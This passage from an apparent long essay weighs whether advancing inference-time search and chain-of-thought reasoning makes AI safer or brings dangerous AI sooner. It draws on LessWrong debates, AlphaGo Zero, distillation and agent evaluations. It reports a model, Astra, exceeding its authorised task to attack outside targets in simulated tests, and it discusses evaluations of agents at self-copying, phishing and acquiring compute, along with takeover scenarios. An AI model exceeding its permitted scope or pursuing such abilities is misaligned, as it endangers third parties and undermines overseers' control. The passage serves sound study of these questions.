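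### A preview of the next model

The September 2024 LessWrong post that linked chain of thought to slower takeoff also suggested a way to find out what a model will be capable of before training it. A developer about to train model N+1 with 100 times the compute of model N could first test N with 100 times its usual inference-time compute.

Normally, a developer first sees a new dangerous ability in a freshly trained model that hasn't yet been taught to refuse harmful requests, and several such abilities may appear at once. With the preview, the developer is working with model N, which it already knows and has trained to behave safely. The developer can ask N to design something dangerous in simulation and see how far it gets. If N fails even with 100 times the compute, then N+1 should fail with the ordinary amount. Dangerous abilities would then tend to appear one at a time, in a familiar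 model. One commenter who had been arguing against the poster agreed that this makes development safer, other things being equal.

The test is also affordable. When o3 appeared, its most expensive setting cost roughly $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A hundred tasks at that price would cost about $300,000, far less than training a leading model.

Several commenters doubted that extra inference can substitute for extra training. One said that no amount of inference would let GPT-2, a model from 2019, solve the problems on a difficult American school mathematics exam. Someone replied that nobody had trained GPT-2 to use a chain of thought. That may be true, but a developer that has to retrain the old model is doing more than testing the model it has. The first commenter also gave less than a 5% chance that a modest amount of chain-of-thought training would bring GPT-2 to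 GPT-4's level.

Another commenter argued by analogy with people that if an expert needs a month to solve a problem, a less able person who has failed after 20 years probably won't succeed after 40. The supporters replied that the comparison was unfair, because gains from inference come with each *multiplication* of compute, and doubling it is a very small step. They also said human experience is weak evidence here, since people never get to think about a problem for thousands of years. Neither side had measurements for the kind of task that matters most. The factor of 100 looks too low, since published estimates suggest that matching 100 times more training takes about 1,000 times more inference.

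These objections do different amounts of damage depending on how the test turns out. If model N succeeds with extra compute, the developer has a useful warning whether or not inference and training are interchangeable. If N fails, the developer can relax only if more inference would have revealed the ability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that N+1 will have some dangerous ability, and that the preview would catch it 70% of the time. After a failed test the chance falls to 7%. If the preview would catch it only 30% of the time, the chance falls to just 15%. (These numbers are invented, and they assume no false alarms.)

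The preview may also measure the wrong thing. The March 2026 study found that models had less control over their chains of thought when they reasoned for longer. Giving GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol far more time to think might therefore have suggested that the next model would have little control, when Astra had a lot. Extra written reasoning also can't show how much a better-trained model will do without writing anything. Testers also want to know about more than ability. In simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, described by Financial Express, Astra went beyond its authorised task and completed an attack on outside targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling Astra more explicitly what was off limits greatly reduced this, so the difference wasn't simply one of skill, and it is unclear what giving the older model more compute would have revealed.

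The preview also works less well if customers already use a lot of inference compute. It compares N at 100 times the usual amount with N+1 at the usual amount, but people can give N+1 extra compute too. To preview N+1 at its most expensive setting, testers have to give N 100 times the most compute that anyone already uses with it. If that maximum costs $3,000 a task, the test would cost $300,000 a task, assuming N can make use of the extra compute. The preview depends on testers being able to spend much more than users normally do, and advancing search commercially tends to close that gap.

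Finally, the test itself could be dangerous. A commenter asked how anyone would safely give a model 100 times the compute to see whether it could take over the world. The poster compared this to designing a tall building or a bomb, where engineers write down a design and test it in simulation. The commenter answered that tall buildings are very predictable and biological weapons much less so. Developers have since had some practical experience of the problem. OpenAI imposed strict controls on training and evaluations after the attack on Hugging Face, to address vulnerabilities the incident had exposed, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Previewing an ability is still safer than meeting it unprepared, provided the test environment is built to contain a stronger system than the developer thinks it has.

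### Expensive systems and the number of copies

Ryan Kidd, who helps run the AI safety training programme MATS, made the argument from cost in January 2025, shortly after OpenAI announced o3. He was responding to Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who had described a version of the overhang in which chips are left free after training. Karnofsky imagined those chips running several hundred million copies of the first human-level AI for about a year each. The copies wouldn't need to be smarter than people to overpower them, because there would be so many and they would work so fast.

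Kidd observed that o3's best results cost around $3,000 a task. If the first human-level systems were similarly expensive, they would cost about 1,000 times more to run than people had expected, and Karnofsky's scenario would look much less plausible. Kidd became less worried about huge numbers of copies and slightly more worried about a single system that was much more intelligent than people.

The arithmetic is less comforting than it first appears. Dividing 300 million copies by 1,000 leaves 300,000, which is still far more researchers than any AI company employs. Prices also fall. Kidd himself put the fall in inference costs at about tenfold a year. At that rate a $3,000 task costs $300 after one year, $30 after two and $3 after three, and the same computers can run 300 million copies by the end. In general, the time it takes for an initial cost disadvantage to disappear is:

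**Years = log(extra cost at first) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)**

| Extra cost at first | Prices fall threefold a year | Prices fall tenfold a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3 years |

New chips would shorten these periods because the total amount of hardware keeps growing. The savings could also arrive unevenly. On the day OpenAI announced o3, Sam Altman said that the much smaller o3-mini would beat o1 on many coding tasks at a fraction of the cost. But the tenfold figure applies to a *fixed* level of performance. If developers keep spending the savings on more reasoning, the very best performance could stay expensive indefinitely.

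High costs therefore delay the use of an ability on a massive scale, perhaps by a few years after its first expensive demonstration. This delay is an advantage if governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. It helps less if the few affordable copies go to the most consequential work. A commenter on the 2024 post thought it obvious that an AI company would first use a very capable system for its own research. A reader of Kidd's analysis suggested that high running costs might lead developers to keep such a system private and use its output to train cheaper successors. Outsiders would then get little warning, because they would never see the expensive version.

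Kidd thought that the cost of inference would also affect theft. A model that relies on inference can be smaller, and a smaller file is easier to smuggle out of a data centre. But a thief would need a great deal of computing power to get much out of it, so most terrorist groups couldn't make much use of it, though a country with plenty of chips could.

Kidd called the shift to inference weakly positive for safety on balance, provided it barely affected timelines. But he also thought it might bring AGI a year closer, in line with forecasts on two public sites at the time. He had also considered extra reinforcement learning on chains of thought mildly good news, because he expected it to reward good reasoning steps. He later withdrew that view and said more such training would make him more worried.

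Kidd's optimism about readable reasoning also depended on developers banning reasoning in forms other than language. But a company trying to reduce the price of a very expensive model has a strong reason to allow such reasoning by using looped transformers, which can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, according to studies that Kahn cites. The switch would also let the company run two to ten times as many copies of the model with the same computing power. When Astra appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, was still urging Pachocki to help create an industry standard that would keep chains of thought readable.

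## The objection that better search brings dangerous AI closer

Better search makes AI more capable, which is a drawback for people who think AI is already advancing too fast, even if readable reasoning and early warnings are reasons to prefer it to larger models. Conjecture made this objection in February 2023 in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, the essay that prompted Christiano's long comment on clawback. It argued that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI (AGI whose aims conflict with people's) should regard faster public progress towards AGI as "obviously bad". Conjecture accepted that some circumstances might justify speeding up, but it wanted overwhelming arguments, partly because people already have financial and social incentives to find merely plausible ones. It later explained that it mainly objected to deliberate acceleration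 in the name of safety, rather than to safety research that happens to make models more useful.

### Conjecture's two "dangerous arguments"

Conjecture called it dangerous to argue that advancing capabilities does little harm if somebody else would soon make the same advance. It answered that research works like an efficient market only when many well-informed people compete. Few researchers worked at the leading edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one of them might not occur to the rest.

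Conjecture also worried that the effects add up when everyone reasons this way. If 100 safety researchers each bring powerful AI forward by three days, together they bring it forward by 300 days. That total is too high if they all find the same few ideas, because the second person to find an idea adds nothing. If they find different ideas, the total is about right, but it is less likely that somebody else would soon have made each advance anyway.

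The other justification, the usual one for advancing search, is that developers should get as much as they can out of existing models so that nobody is surprised later. Conjecture replied that there is no clear distinction between removing an overhang and discovering a capability. If somebody finds a prompt that makes an old model much better at mathematics, they have removed some of the overhang and also made AI more capable.

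Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind whose views the essay had criticised, didn't see why this was a rebuttal, because Christiano's point was that discovering capabilities has the benefit of removing overhangs. Shah agreed that leaving less time for alignment research is bad, all else equal, and said that nobody in the debate thought advancing capabilities was uniformly good. So the two sides agree that advancing capabilities both removes overhangs and leaves less time for alignment research, but they disagree about the size of each effect.

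Conjecture's example was chain of thought. It said the technique had taken a few years to spread beyond a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on language models, and that this delay had "drastically" slowed progress. Shah asked for evidence. Christiano thought the delay had made almost no difference to timelines, and asked what important capability had come from training models to use chains of thought, since ChatGPT didn't depend on it. That was a fair question in early 2023, but reasoning models have since provided an example. Conjecture was right that developers would turn a prompting trick into a training method, though it may have been wrong about how much the delay mattered.

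Conjecture also argued that nobody knows which capabilities are safe on which models. It compared each advance made without solving alignment to a roll of a die that becomes more heavily weighted against us as capabilities improve. Even if GPT-5 turned out to be safe by itself, it might become dangerous once people combined it with other techniques, and no theory could predict whether it would.

A defender of early search can reply that if new techniques get riskier to try as models get stronger, it is better to try them on a weak model, where mistakes do less damage. But as Conjecture pointed out, developers build later models to use techniques found on earlier ones, so a technique that is harmless with GPT-3 is also available when a much stronger model arrives. Finding it early is useful practice if somebody would have found it before the dangerous model anyway, but otherwise it makes that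 model more dangerous.

### Whether early gains compound

Conjecture's remaining claim was that small gains made early have large effects later. Its graph showed two curves of AI capability rising towards a red line that marked the first "lethal" AGI. One curve had a small early increase and reached the line much sooner.

Shah replied that the increase in the graph wasn't small. It equaled between a third and a half of the time left before catastrophe, so somebody would have had to match what the entire field would achieve in that period. He thought this might take a discovery as large as getting GPT-3's performance with GPT-2's compute. He wished Conjecture would write down equations and put numbers into them.

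Conjecture answered that the graph was only meant to illustrate compounding, and that more equations would not be a good use of its time. It instead gave the example of a discovery that brings an extra $2 billion of investment into AI. If this grows by 20% a year, the extra amount after ten years is far more than $2 billion.

This is true, but everything else has grown too. Suppose that the discovery raised total investment from $20 billion to $22 billion, and that investment grows 20% a year. Ten years later, the total would be about $124 billion without the discovery and $136 billion with it. The gap has grown from $2 billion to $12 billion, but it still equals about six months of growth. Shah asked why the value of a discovery should be measured in dollars, and why the same discovery would be worth only $2 billion if somebody made it later. In this example, a discovery that raised investment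 by 10% ten years later would be worth $12 billion.

Shah's general point was about exponential growth, in which capability rises at a rate proportional to its current level. If capability doubles every year, a one-off gain of 10% brings every later milestone forward by the time capability would otherwise have taken to grow 10%, which is log₂(1.1) ≈ 0.14 years, or about 50 days. The shift is the same whenever the gain occurs. Another commenter suggested thinking of the gain as sliding the curve sideways, so that a small shift early on stays equally small later.

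A third commenter, who worked at OpenAI, agreed with Shah about exponential growth but thought that early gains might matter more if growth were hyperbolic. Nobody in the discussion worked this out, but the calculation is short. In the simplest version, capability *C* rises at a rate proportional to its square:

**Rate of progress = k × C²**

Here *k* is a constant. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the curve reaches infinity after a finite time, 1 ÷ (*k* × *C*). Nothing real becomes infinite, but the formula is a reasonable stand-in for AI that speeds up its own development until something stops it. A 10% gain divides the time remaining by 1.1, which removes about 9% of it, or 332 days if ten years are left and 33 days if one year is left.

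Early gains therefore lose more time in this model, but they don't grow after they are made. With ten years left, capability is rising by only about 10% a year, so a 10% gain is almost a year's progress for the whole field. With one year left, the field makes the same gain in about a month. In both models, the time lost equals the time everyone else would have needed to make the same advance. Shah's rule holds whenever the pace of progress depends only on how capable AI already is.

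This helps the defenders of early search less than it might seem. Normally, hardly anyone could advance the whole field by a year in a single step, but Christiano's argument is about areas that companies have neglected, such as agents. The more neglected an area is, the more easily somebody can make a gain large enough to matter.

The defenders usually assume instead that there is a fixed stock of easy gains. Suppose larger models and better chips double capability every year, better search could multiply it by four, once, and the dangerous threshold is 64 times today's level. AI reaches the threshold in year 4 whether somebody perfects search now or in year 3, because four doublings give a factor of 16 and search supplies the other 4. Early discovery makes AI more capable in the meantime but doesn't change the date.

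| How progress grows | Effect of a 10% gain ten years before the threshold | Effect of the same gain one year before |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exponential, doubling every year | 50 days sooner | 50 days sooner |
| Hyperbolic | 332 days sooner | 33 days sooner |
| Fixed stock, which others would use up before the threshold | No change | No change |

(For hyperbolic growth, the threshold is the point at which the curve becomes infinite. For any lower threshold, the gain removes slightly more than 9% of the time remaining.)

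In Christiano's terms, *c* is 0 in the first two models, because none of the lost time comes back, and 1 in the third, because all of it does. His guess for agents is 0.5.

The result for a fixed stock depends on its last condition. If nobody would otherwise have perfected search until year 5, finding it now brings the threshold forward by a year. But waiting would make capability jump in year 5 from 32 times today's level to 128 times, which is twice the threshold. Defenders of early search want to avoid this kind of surprise, and in this example avoiding it means reaching the threshold a year sooner.

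### When closing an overhang does no harm

The commenter from OpenAI also set out when closing an overhang would be *obviously* good. There would have to be an extremely high chance that somebody would close it sooner or later. Closing it early would also have to leave later capabilities unchanged, which requires three further things:

- Nobody invests more, or invests sooner, because of impressive demonstrations.
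- Having longer to work with the better systems doesn't lead to new discoveries.
- The overhang isn't the only thing standing between us and AGI.

The commenter illustrated this with an imaginary button. Suppose everyone knew that AGI was ten years away. Pressing the button would produce five years of capabilities research at once, then halt progress for five years, after which research would continue as it would have otherwise. AGI would arrive on the same date, but people would have the year-5 systems immediately and could study them for five years before anything stronger appeared.

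Nobody has such a button, and the commenter concluded that it was usually prudent to leave overhangs alone. Shah objected that this amounted to rejecting anything with a negative effect, however many positive effects it had. The commenter then made a weaker claim, that the benefits of closing an overhang are *usually* much smaller than the harm from shorter timelines. Shah asked for an argument for that too, and the commenter mainly pointed to the strong incentives to work on capabilities. If the conditions aren't met, closing an overhang does some harm, but that doesn't show that the harm exceeds the benefit.

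Still, the conditions are a useful test of search. At least for simple methods such as chain of thought, the condition that somebody would eventually find them anyway is easy to meet. The condition about investment is much harder to meet, because a developer whose model visibly improves with more computation has a reason to buy more. The condition about new discoveries is the hardest to meet, because search can produce training data for a better model.

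### How search can train its successor

If better search helps to produce a stronger model, and the stronger model then searches better, each improvement creates room for another. The easy gains that Christiano calls "dry tinder" would then be replenished as they were used, whereas a fixed stock would run out.

Thomas Anthony and colleagues described such a method, called expert iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and tried it on the board game Hex. They compared it to the way people develop intuition by repeatedly thinking hard about a subject. The "apprentice" is a neural network that chooses a move immediately, and the "expert" is a slow tree search that looks ahead. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert's choices. The improved network then guides the search towards better moves or helps to judge the positions it reaches, which makes the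 expert stronger too. Christiano independently proposed much the same idea for AI safety, and the term "distillation" in Ord's account comes from that proposal.

AlphaGo Zero is the best-known success. Its training, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, went like this:

1. The developers started with a network whose parameters were random, so it knew nothing about Go except the rules built into the program around it.
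2. The program played against itself. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each one followed a line of play, favouring moves that had worked well in earlier simulations and promising moves that the search had rarely tried. The network then evaluated the position at the end of the line.
3. The program counted how often the simulations had chosen each move. The most popular moves were usually much stronger than the network's immediate suggestions.
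4. Training adjusted the network to bring its immediate suggestions closer to the results of the search, and its evaluations closer to who actually won.
5. The improved network guided the next round of searches, and the cycle began again.

The first version took 36 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. The developers then trained a larger version for 40 days and compared it with earlier programs, giving each five seconds per move. A rating gap of 200 points means the stronger player should win about 75% of games.

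| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---:|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Within about two years of AlphaGo Fan, which had used search and 176 GPUs, the network was almost as strong without any search. Distillation was only part of the reason. The developers had also improved the network's design, and they found that two of the changes were each worth around 600 points or more.

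After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's rating was still 2,130 points higher with search than without it. Training on the results of search had not used up the benefit of searching, because a better network also made the search better. This is an important difference from the toy examples, where improvement stops once somebody has found all the easy gains.

AlphaGo Zero also makes it harder to argue that early work on search leads to a gradual takeoff. Silver and colleagues reported that learning progressed smoothly, but the system went from random moves to superhuman play in days. If a similar method worked for general reasoning, each step might be small, but the whole process could still be too fast for anyone outside the company developing it to react.

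AlphaGo Zero also casts some doubt on the safety argument. Silver and colleagues trained a second network to imitate expert human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. They thought their system might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". Christiano's hopes for agents like AutoGPT rested partly on their underlying models imitating people. The more a model learns from the results of its own search, the less reason there is to expect its plans to look like human ones.

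Go was an unusually favourable case, though, because its rules are exact, a program can play millions of games against itself, and the winner is always clear. Even so, the larger version stopped improving after 29 million games, which Ord estimates was about 1,160 rounds of search and distillation.

### Whether the same loop works for language models

Reasoning models learn in a related way. A developer has the model write many chains of thought for a problem whose answer a program can check. Training then makes the model more likely to write chains like the ones whose answers passed the check.

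In the earlier example, a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. If training on the results raised that rate to 50%, a single attempt would be as likely to succeed as about 14 attempts were before. The model might also solve harder problems, which it had almost never solved before, once or twice in 100 attempts, and the next round of training could use those successes. This method can't teach the model anything from a problem it never solves.

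Generating many attempts and rewarding the good ones is a crude kind of search, followed by something like distillation. But unlike AlphaGo Zero's network, which learned to play well without search, a reasoning model mostly learns to write longer and better chains of thought, so it still needs inference-time compute when people use it.

Ord describes a version that would be closer to AlphaGo Zero. A developer would let a model reason at length, train a new model to give answers of the same quality immediately, and then repeat the process from this better starting point. Each round might take much less time than the gap between major pre-training runs. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3, which would be at least one round of this process.

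He was far from sure that it would work. The gains might stop after a few rounds, each round might need a larger model, or the engineering might take years. It might also work only in mathematics and programming. When he wrote in October 2025, nobody had publicly shown that a company had successfully used the full cycle on a language model, which he thought was a reason for caution. But companies don't have to disclose how they train their models, so the lack of public examples is limited evidence that none has succeeded.

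Reinforcement learning can also take a lot of computation for what it achieves. According to Ord, xAI reportedly used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on pre-training, without a clearly large improvement in performance, though he called this evidence inconclusive. Reinforcement learning likely takes so much computation partly because a chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens, while checking the final answer shows only whether it is right or wrong. In Go, by contrast, search gave the network a detailed target for every move.

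More recent evidence comes from *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained systems similar to AlphaGo Zero on several board games and recorded their searches. For each position, the record included the chosen move, a plausible alternative and often the opponent's likely reply. A program checked every record by replaying it, and the researchers turned the valid ones into written reasoning to train a language model.

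After training on material that contained no mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, improved its average score across six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6. Its win rate in games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%. This is good evidence that a language model can learn something from search that carries over to a different subject. The evidence is weaker for leading models, because a small model without much further training has a lot of room to improve, and the researchers found that the size of the gain depended on the model.

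The experiment also did not form a loop, because the game-playing systems stayed fixed and the improved language model never helped them search better. Molfetta and colleagues chose this design on purpose. They point out that when a model generates its own training material, the quality of that material depends on the model's current errors and limitations. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because the rules of Go determine who wins. No such rule exists for a business plan or a piece of philosophy, so a model that judges its own work there may become more confident in its mistakes.

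The strongest version of the objection is well supported for games, plausible for mathematics and programming, and speculative for everything else. It still counts against advancing search early, because programming is a large part of AI research, and a loop that worked only in programming could speed up the rest of that research.

### Inference for users and inference for training

Much of the case for early search assumes that developers use the extra computation to answer people's questions. Ord calls this inference-at-deployment, and distinguishes it from inference-during-training, where a developer has a model think for longer to produce training data for the next one. The same methods can serve both uses, with very different consequences.

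If the computation goes to serving users, the first human-level systems may cost more to run than the people they could replace. Ord points out that policymakers could then see demonstrations, and safety researchers could study the systems, before AI had transformed the economy. Defenders of early search hope for something similar.

If the computation goes into training, a company could make its best model much more intelligent without anyone outside knowing. Ord notes that the EU AI Act counts this computation towards its threshold for stricter rules, but only requires oversight once the company puts the model on the European market. Until its release, the public couldn't try the model and governments would have less reason to respond, so the release would be a more abrupt shock. He also thinks that repeated distillation could shorten timelines to AGI. He therefore recommends requiring companies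 to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

Distillation would also undo the argument from cost. By Ryan Kidd's estimate of how quickly prices fall, a system that cost 1,000 times more than expected would take three years to reach the expected price. If a developer could train a new model to give the same answers with a thousandth of the computation, the extra cost would disappear as soon as the new model was ready.

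Search can also help developers return to building larger models. Ord explains that a shortage of high-quality text is one possible reason why scaling up pre-training after GPT-4 brought disappointing gains. A reasoning model can write many proofs and programs, test them, and add the best ones to the data for the next pre-training run. Essays are harder, but a model could write many drafts, edit them heavily and keep the ones it rates highest. Work on search would then remove an obstacle to building larger models, even though part of its appeal was that it offered an alternative to them.

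In Christiano's formula, this would lower *c*, possibly below zero, because a gain in one area would remove a bottleneck in another. Defenders can reply that a developer might use search only to serve its customers, not in training. But a company that has paid for a better search method has good reason to use it for both, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether it was keeping search out of training.

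### Exchanging one overhang for another

Even if developers used search only for their customers, they might leave other overhangs larger. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* explains why using three stocks of unused progress: hardware improvements, software improvements, and money that companies could still spend on training. In the model, the explosive part of takeoff begins when AI reaches a fixed level of capability, regardless of how much each of the three contributed.

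Suppose software, money and hardware each have six steps of progress available, and takeoff begins after developers have used nine of the 18. Nine steps then remain, but the mix depends on which ones developers used. If they used three of each kind, three of each remain. If they used five software steps and four from money and hardware combined, one software step remains, along with eight steps of money and hardware.

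This is a real drawback of advancing search, but the post still concludes that the trade could be worthwhile. AI systems could use up the remaining software improvements very quickly, because they could develop and test many of them on existing chips, whereas building a new supercomputer takes more than a year. On this view, it is therefore better to enter takeoff with unused money and hardware than with unused software improvements.

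The post's calculations mostly concern the opposite policy, in which companies spend more money early. If they use up the stock of money three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff rises slightly, from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.) It rises much more, from 24 to 52, if the calculation also includes the extra chips that larger training runs leave behind to run copies of the finished model. These numbers are only illustrative. The author chose several inputs arbitrarily, worked on the post for 33 hours, and warned that it might be wrong in important ways.

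A commenter also pointed out that the post treats the stock of unspent money as fixed, when it doubles every couple of years as companies produce more AI chips. If it doubles every two years, reaching the threshold two years early would leave half as much unspent money, which would offset some of the unused hardware and money that comes from concentrating on search.

The post also argues for search on the grounds that very elaborate scaffolding might give a company its first AI researchers in 2029 rather than 2030, but only ten expensive ones instead of 10,000 cheaper ones. The author thought this could be safer despite the earlier date, but added that the post was not an argument for shortening timelines. In this model, software work slows takeoff only if it doesn't also increase the number of copies a company can run once training ends. Distillation would increase that number.

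Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to this kind of hope in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power might still be clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs. Those could soon lead to a thousand smarter-than-human AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people. They see plenty of room for such improvements, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

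The reply depends on an AI being able to find these improvements quickly, which nobody has shown. New chip designs would still have to go through factories, but better algorithms wouldn't. If an AI company had ten very expensive AI systems doing research, an obvious first project for them would be finding a way to run 10,000.

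## The objection that the argument excuses acceleration

Some critics distrust the argument for early search because of who benefits from it. AI companies pay people to make AI more capable, and those people have an obvious reason to welcome the idea that this is also the safe thing to do. They will tend to find and repeat arguments for it, whether or not the arguments are true. One company can also release a better agent without convincing anyone else first.

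This is a problem if reasons for going ahead get more attention than they deserve, even if nobody is lying.

### Conjecture's case for a higher burden of proof

In *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Conjecture listed some of the rewards for capabilities work: venture capital, published papers, prestige, and excitement about each new language model. It argued that because so much money and time goes into capabilities, people will find evidence in favor of this work more quickly and easily than evidence against it. The few alignment researchers have limited time to respond.

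Conjecture compared advancing capabilities to stealing. Most people accept that theft is occasionally necessary, but they would want very good evidence before believing a thief's claim that his own theft was necessary.

Its other concern was that any organisation can act alone. This is a version of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone. Suppose ten organisations each consider publishing a technique that would do harm, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With 30 organisations it is about 96%. An organisation can correct for this by demanding more evidence than it would need if nobody else faced the same choice, or by asking the others first. The chance is lower when the organisations rely on the same evidence, because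 they then tend to make the same mistakes.

Rohin Shah agreed with Conjecture that, in the wider world, far more effort goes into arguments for capabilities than into arguments against. But he thought its account of the incentives did not fit the people it was addressing, who already saw a serious risk of catastrophe. The only attempts he could find to persuade them to speed up were a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and one short post by somebody else. He later remembered two more arguments, that geopolitics might get worse and that AGI could help with the world's other problems, but he still thought much more effort had gone into arguments for caution.

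He also pointed out that "somebody else will do it soon" is only a claim that the harm is small, not an argument for advancing capabilities, so nobody could reasonably use it to defend pure capabilities work.

Shah's experience of the incentives was also different. He had worked on alignment at DeepMind and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He predicted that many alignment researchers would feel uneasy about contributing to something that could end humanity, and that their friends would think better of them for working on safety. That social pressure and the wish to do something important influenced him most. The commenter from OpenAI, by contrast, said that capabilities work was easier to fund and carried more prestige. The commenter also felt tempted by wishful thinking, because anyone who expects a catastrophe would love to be wrong.

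Conjecture answered that alignment researchers are part of the wider world too, and that many work at AI companies or have friends who do. Shah said he wouldn't have objected if Conjecture had only warned researchers in places where capabilities work has high status that they might be biased.

That narrower warning seems right, and it applies to some people much more than others. Hiring strengthens it, because a company committed to rapid development will mostly attract safety researchers who can accept rapid development. Widespread agreement among its staff is therefore weak evidence that the policy is wise, even if none of them has ever changed their mind.

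### How much higher the burden should be

Conjecture's demand for "overwhelming" arguments is hard to apply. Shah disliked talk of burdens of proof altogether and wanted people to argue about the size of the effects.

Christiano guesses that, for agents, half of each lost day comes back and later days count double. Some extra scrutiny is reasonable because these guesses only just break even, so a small bias could change the answer. If wishful thinking had inflated both guesses by 25%, the true values would be 0.4 and 1.6, and the net value would be −1 + 0.4 × 1.6 = −0.36. Excessive caution would matter just as much in the other direction.

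Another reason to scrutinize the argument doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives. In a LessWrong discussion of whether to pause AI, where several people were tired of hearing about compute overhang, one argued that bringing powerful AI closer is the direct effect of acceleration, while a smaller overhang is a side effect. Side effects are sometimes larger than direct effects but usually aren't, so anyone who claims that this one is larger should have to show it for the proposal at hand. This is a better standard than Conjecture's because it applies equally to a company executive and an unpaid researcher.

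Christiano tried to meet a standard like this for ordinary safety research that happens to make AI more capable. In a comment under Conjecture's essay, he used three quantities:

- *A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers.
- *B* is how much their work speeds up capabilities, compared with working on capabilities directly.
- *C* is how bad a month of extra capabilities progress is, compared with how good a month of extra safety progress is.

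**Harm ÷ benefit = A × B × C**

He guessed that *A* was between 1% and 10%, *B* was 10% and *C* was 10, which makes the harm 1% to 10% of the benefit. He thought other corrections brought it down to about 1%. He said that most of the safety community would put *B* closer to 100%, or even 1,000% for good alignment work. The harm would be 10% to 100% of the benefit if *B* were 100%, and one to ten times the benefit if *B* were 1,000%.

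When the argument is written this way, critics can see exactly which number to dispute. Deliberate work on search needs a stronger defence than safety research that advances capabilities as a side effect, because somebody who improves search in order to make AI more capable has a *B* of about 100% by definition. The benefits of that work therefore have to come from clawback or from safer systems.

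### ARC Evals and what to publish about agents

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano wanted ARC Evals (now METR) to share its tasks, its results and its impressions of what agents did well and badly. He also wanted it to share small improvements in agent design when the results would be hard to explain without them.

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues connected language models such as GPT-4 to software that could run commands on a computer and use a web browser. They gave the agents 12 tasks, ranging from looking something up on Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign. They wanted to see how close the agents were to being able to make money, obtain computing power, copy themselves and adapt to changes around them.

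Christiano co-wrote the paper and headed ARC Evals' parent organisation, so he had a professional reason to want the work published, although he wasn't selling agents.

According to ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work*, the group published the report to improve understanding of dangerous capabilities and to advance safety testing. As a precaution during the tests, a person approved every action an agent took on the web, though experimenters sometimes let an agent take several routine steps elsewhere without approving each one.

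Readers worried that AI companies might compete for the best score. One suggested reporting only the best performance on each task, without naming the model. ARC Evals replied that it had so far published only how many agents completed each task, which also made models hard to compare. In this respect, the group disclosed less than Christiano's argument would have allowed.

Keeping the agents' design secret would probably have achieved little. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes how someone outside the group wrote a separate agent and reproduced the results. The outsider had the report to work from, so this is an imperfect test of what would have happened without publication. But it supports Christiano's view that a small team could build such agents cheaply.

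The decision to publish didn't depend on the overhang argument, so Christiano had little need of it as an excuse. He was comfortable publishing because the information was valuable in itself and because better agents might be good for safety, and either reason was enough on its own. Habryka rejected the claim about better agents but still guessed that sharing the information was good overall.

A later critic of METR described a more lasting problem. If testers fail to bring out everything a model can do, people may become too confident that it is safe. If they succeed, they have found ways to make models more capable, and publishing those methods helps everyone who builds agents. To one researcher designing a test of scientific ability, standard prompting and light training seemed acceptable, but repeatedly improving the scaffolding, the software around the model, felt too much like making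 it better at science. That limit is sensible, but a developer with fewer scruples may then get more out of the model than the test did.

### Open Philanthropy's survey

Ajeya Cotra faced a similar decision in 2023, when she was a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. She wanted to pay researchers to measure what language models could do in the real world. She expected this to shorten timelines to powerful AI, because it might reveal commercial uses, attract investment and help researchers improve their models. But she thought the benefits were larger. Better measurements could convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and would let governments and companies base precautions on what AI could actually do.

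To check that she wasn't falling for the unilateralist's curse, she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time on existential risk from AI for several years. She tried to include academics, company employees, policy researchers and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was especially pessimistic about AI. Thirty replied. Asked whether the project would be good or bad, ignoring what else she could do with her time, they answered:

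| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---:|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first instincts were less favourable. Only 16 liked the idea immediately, and 11 felt torn.

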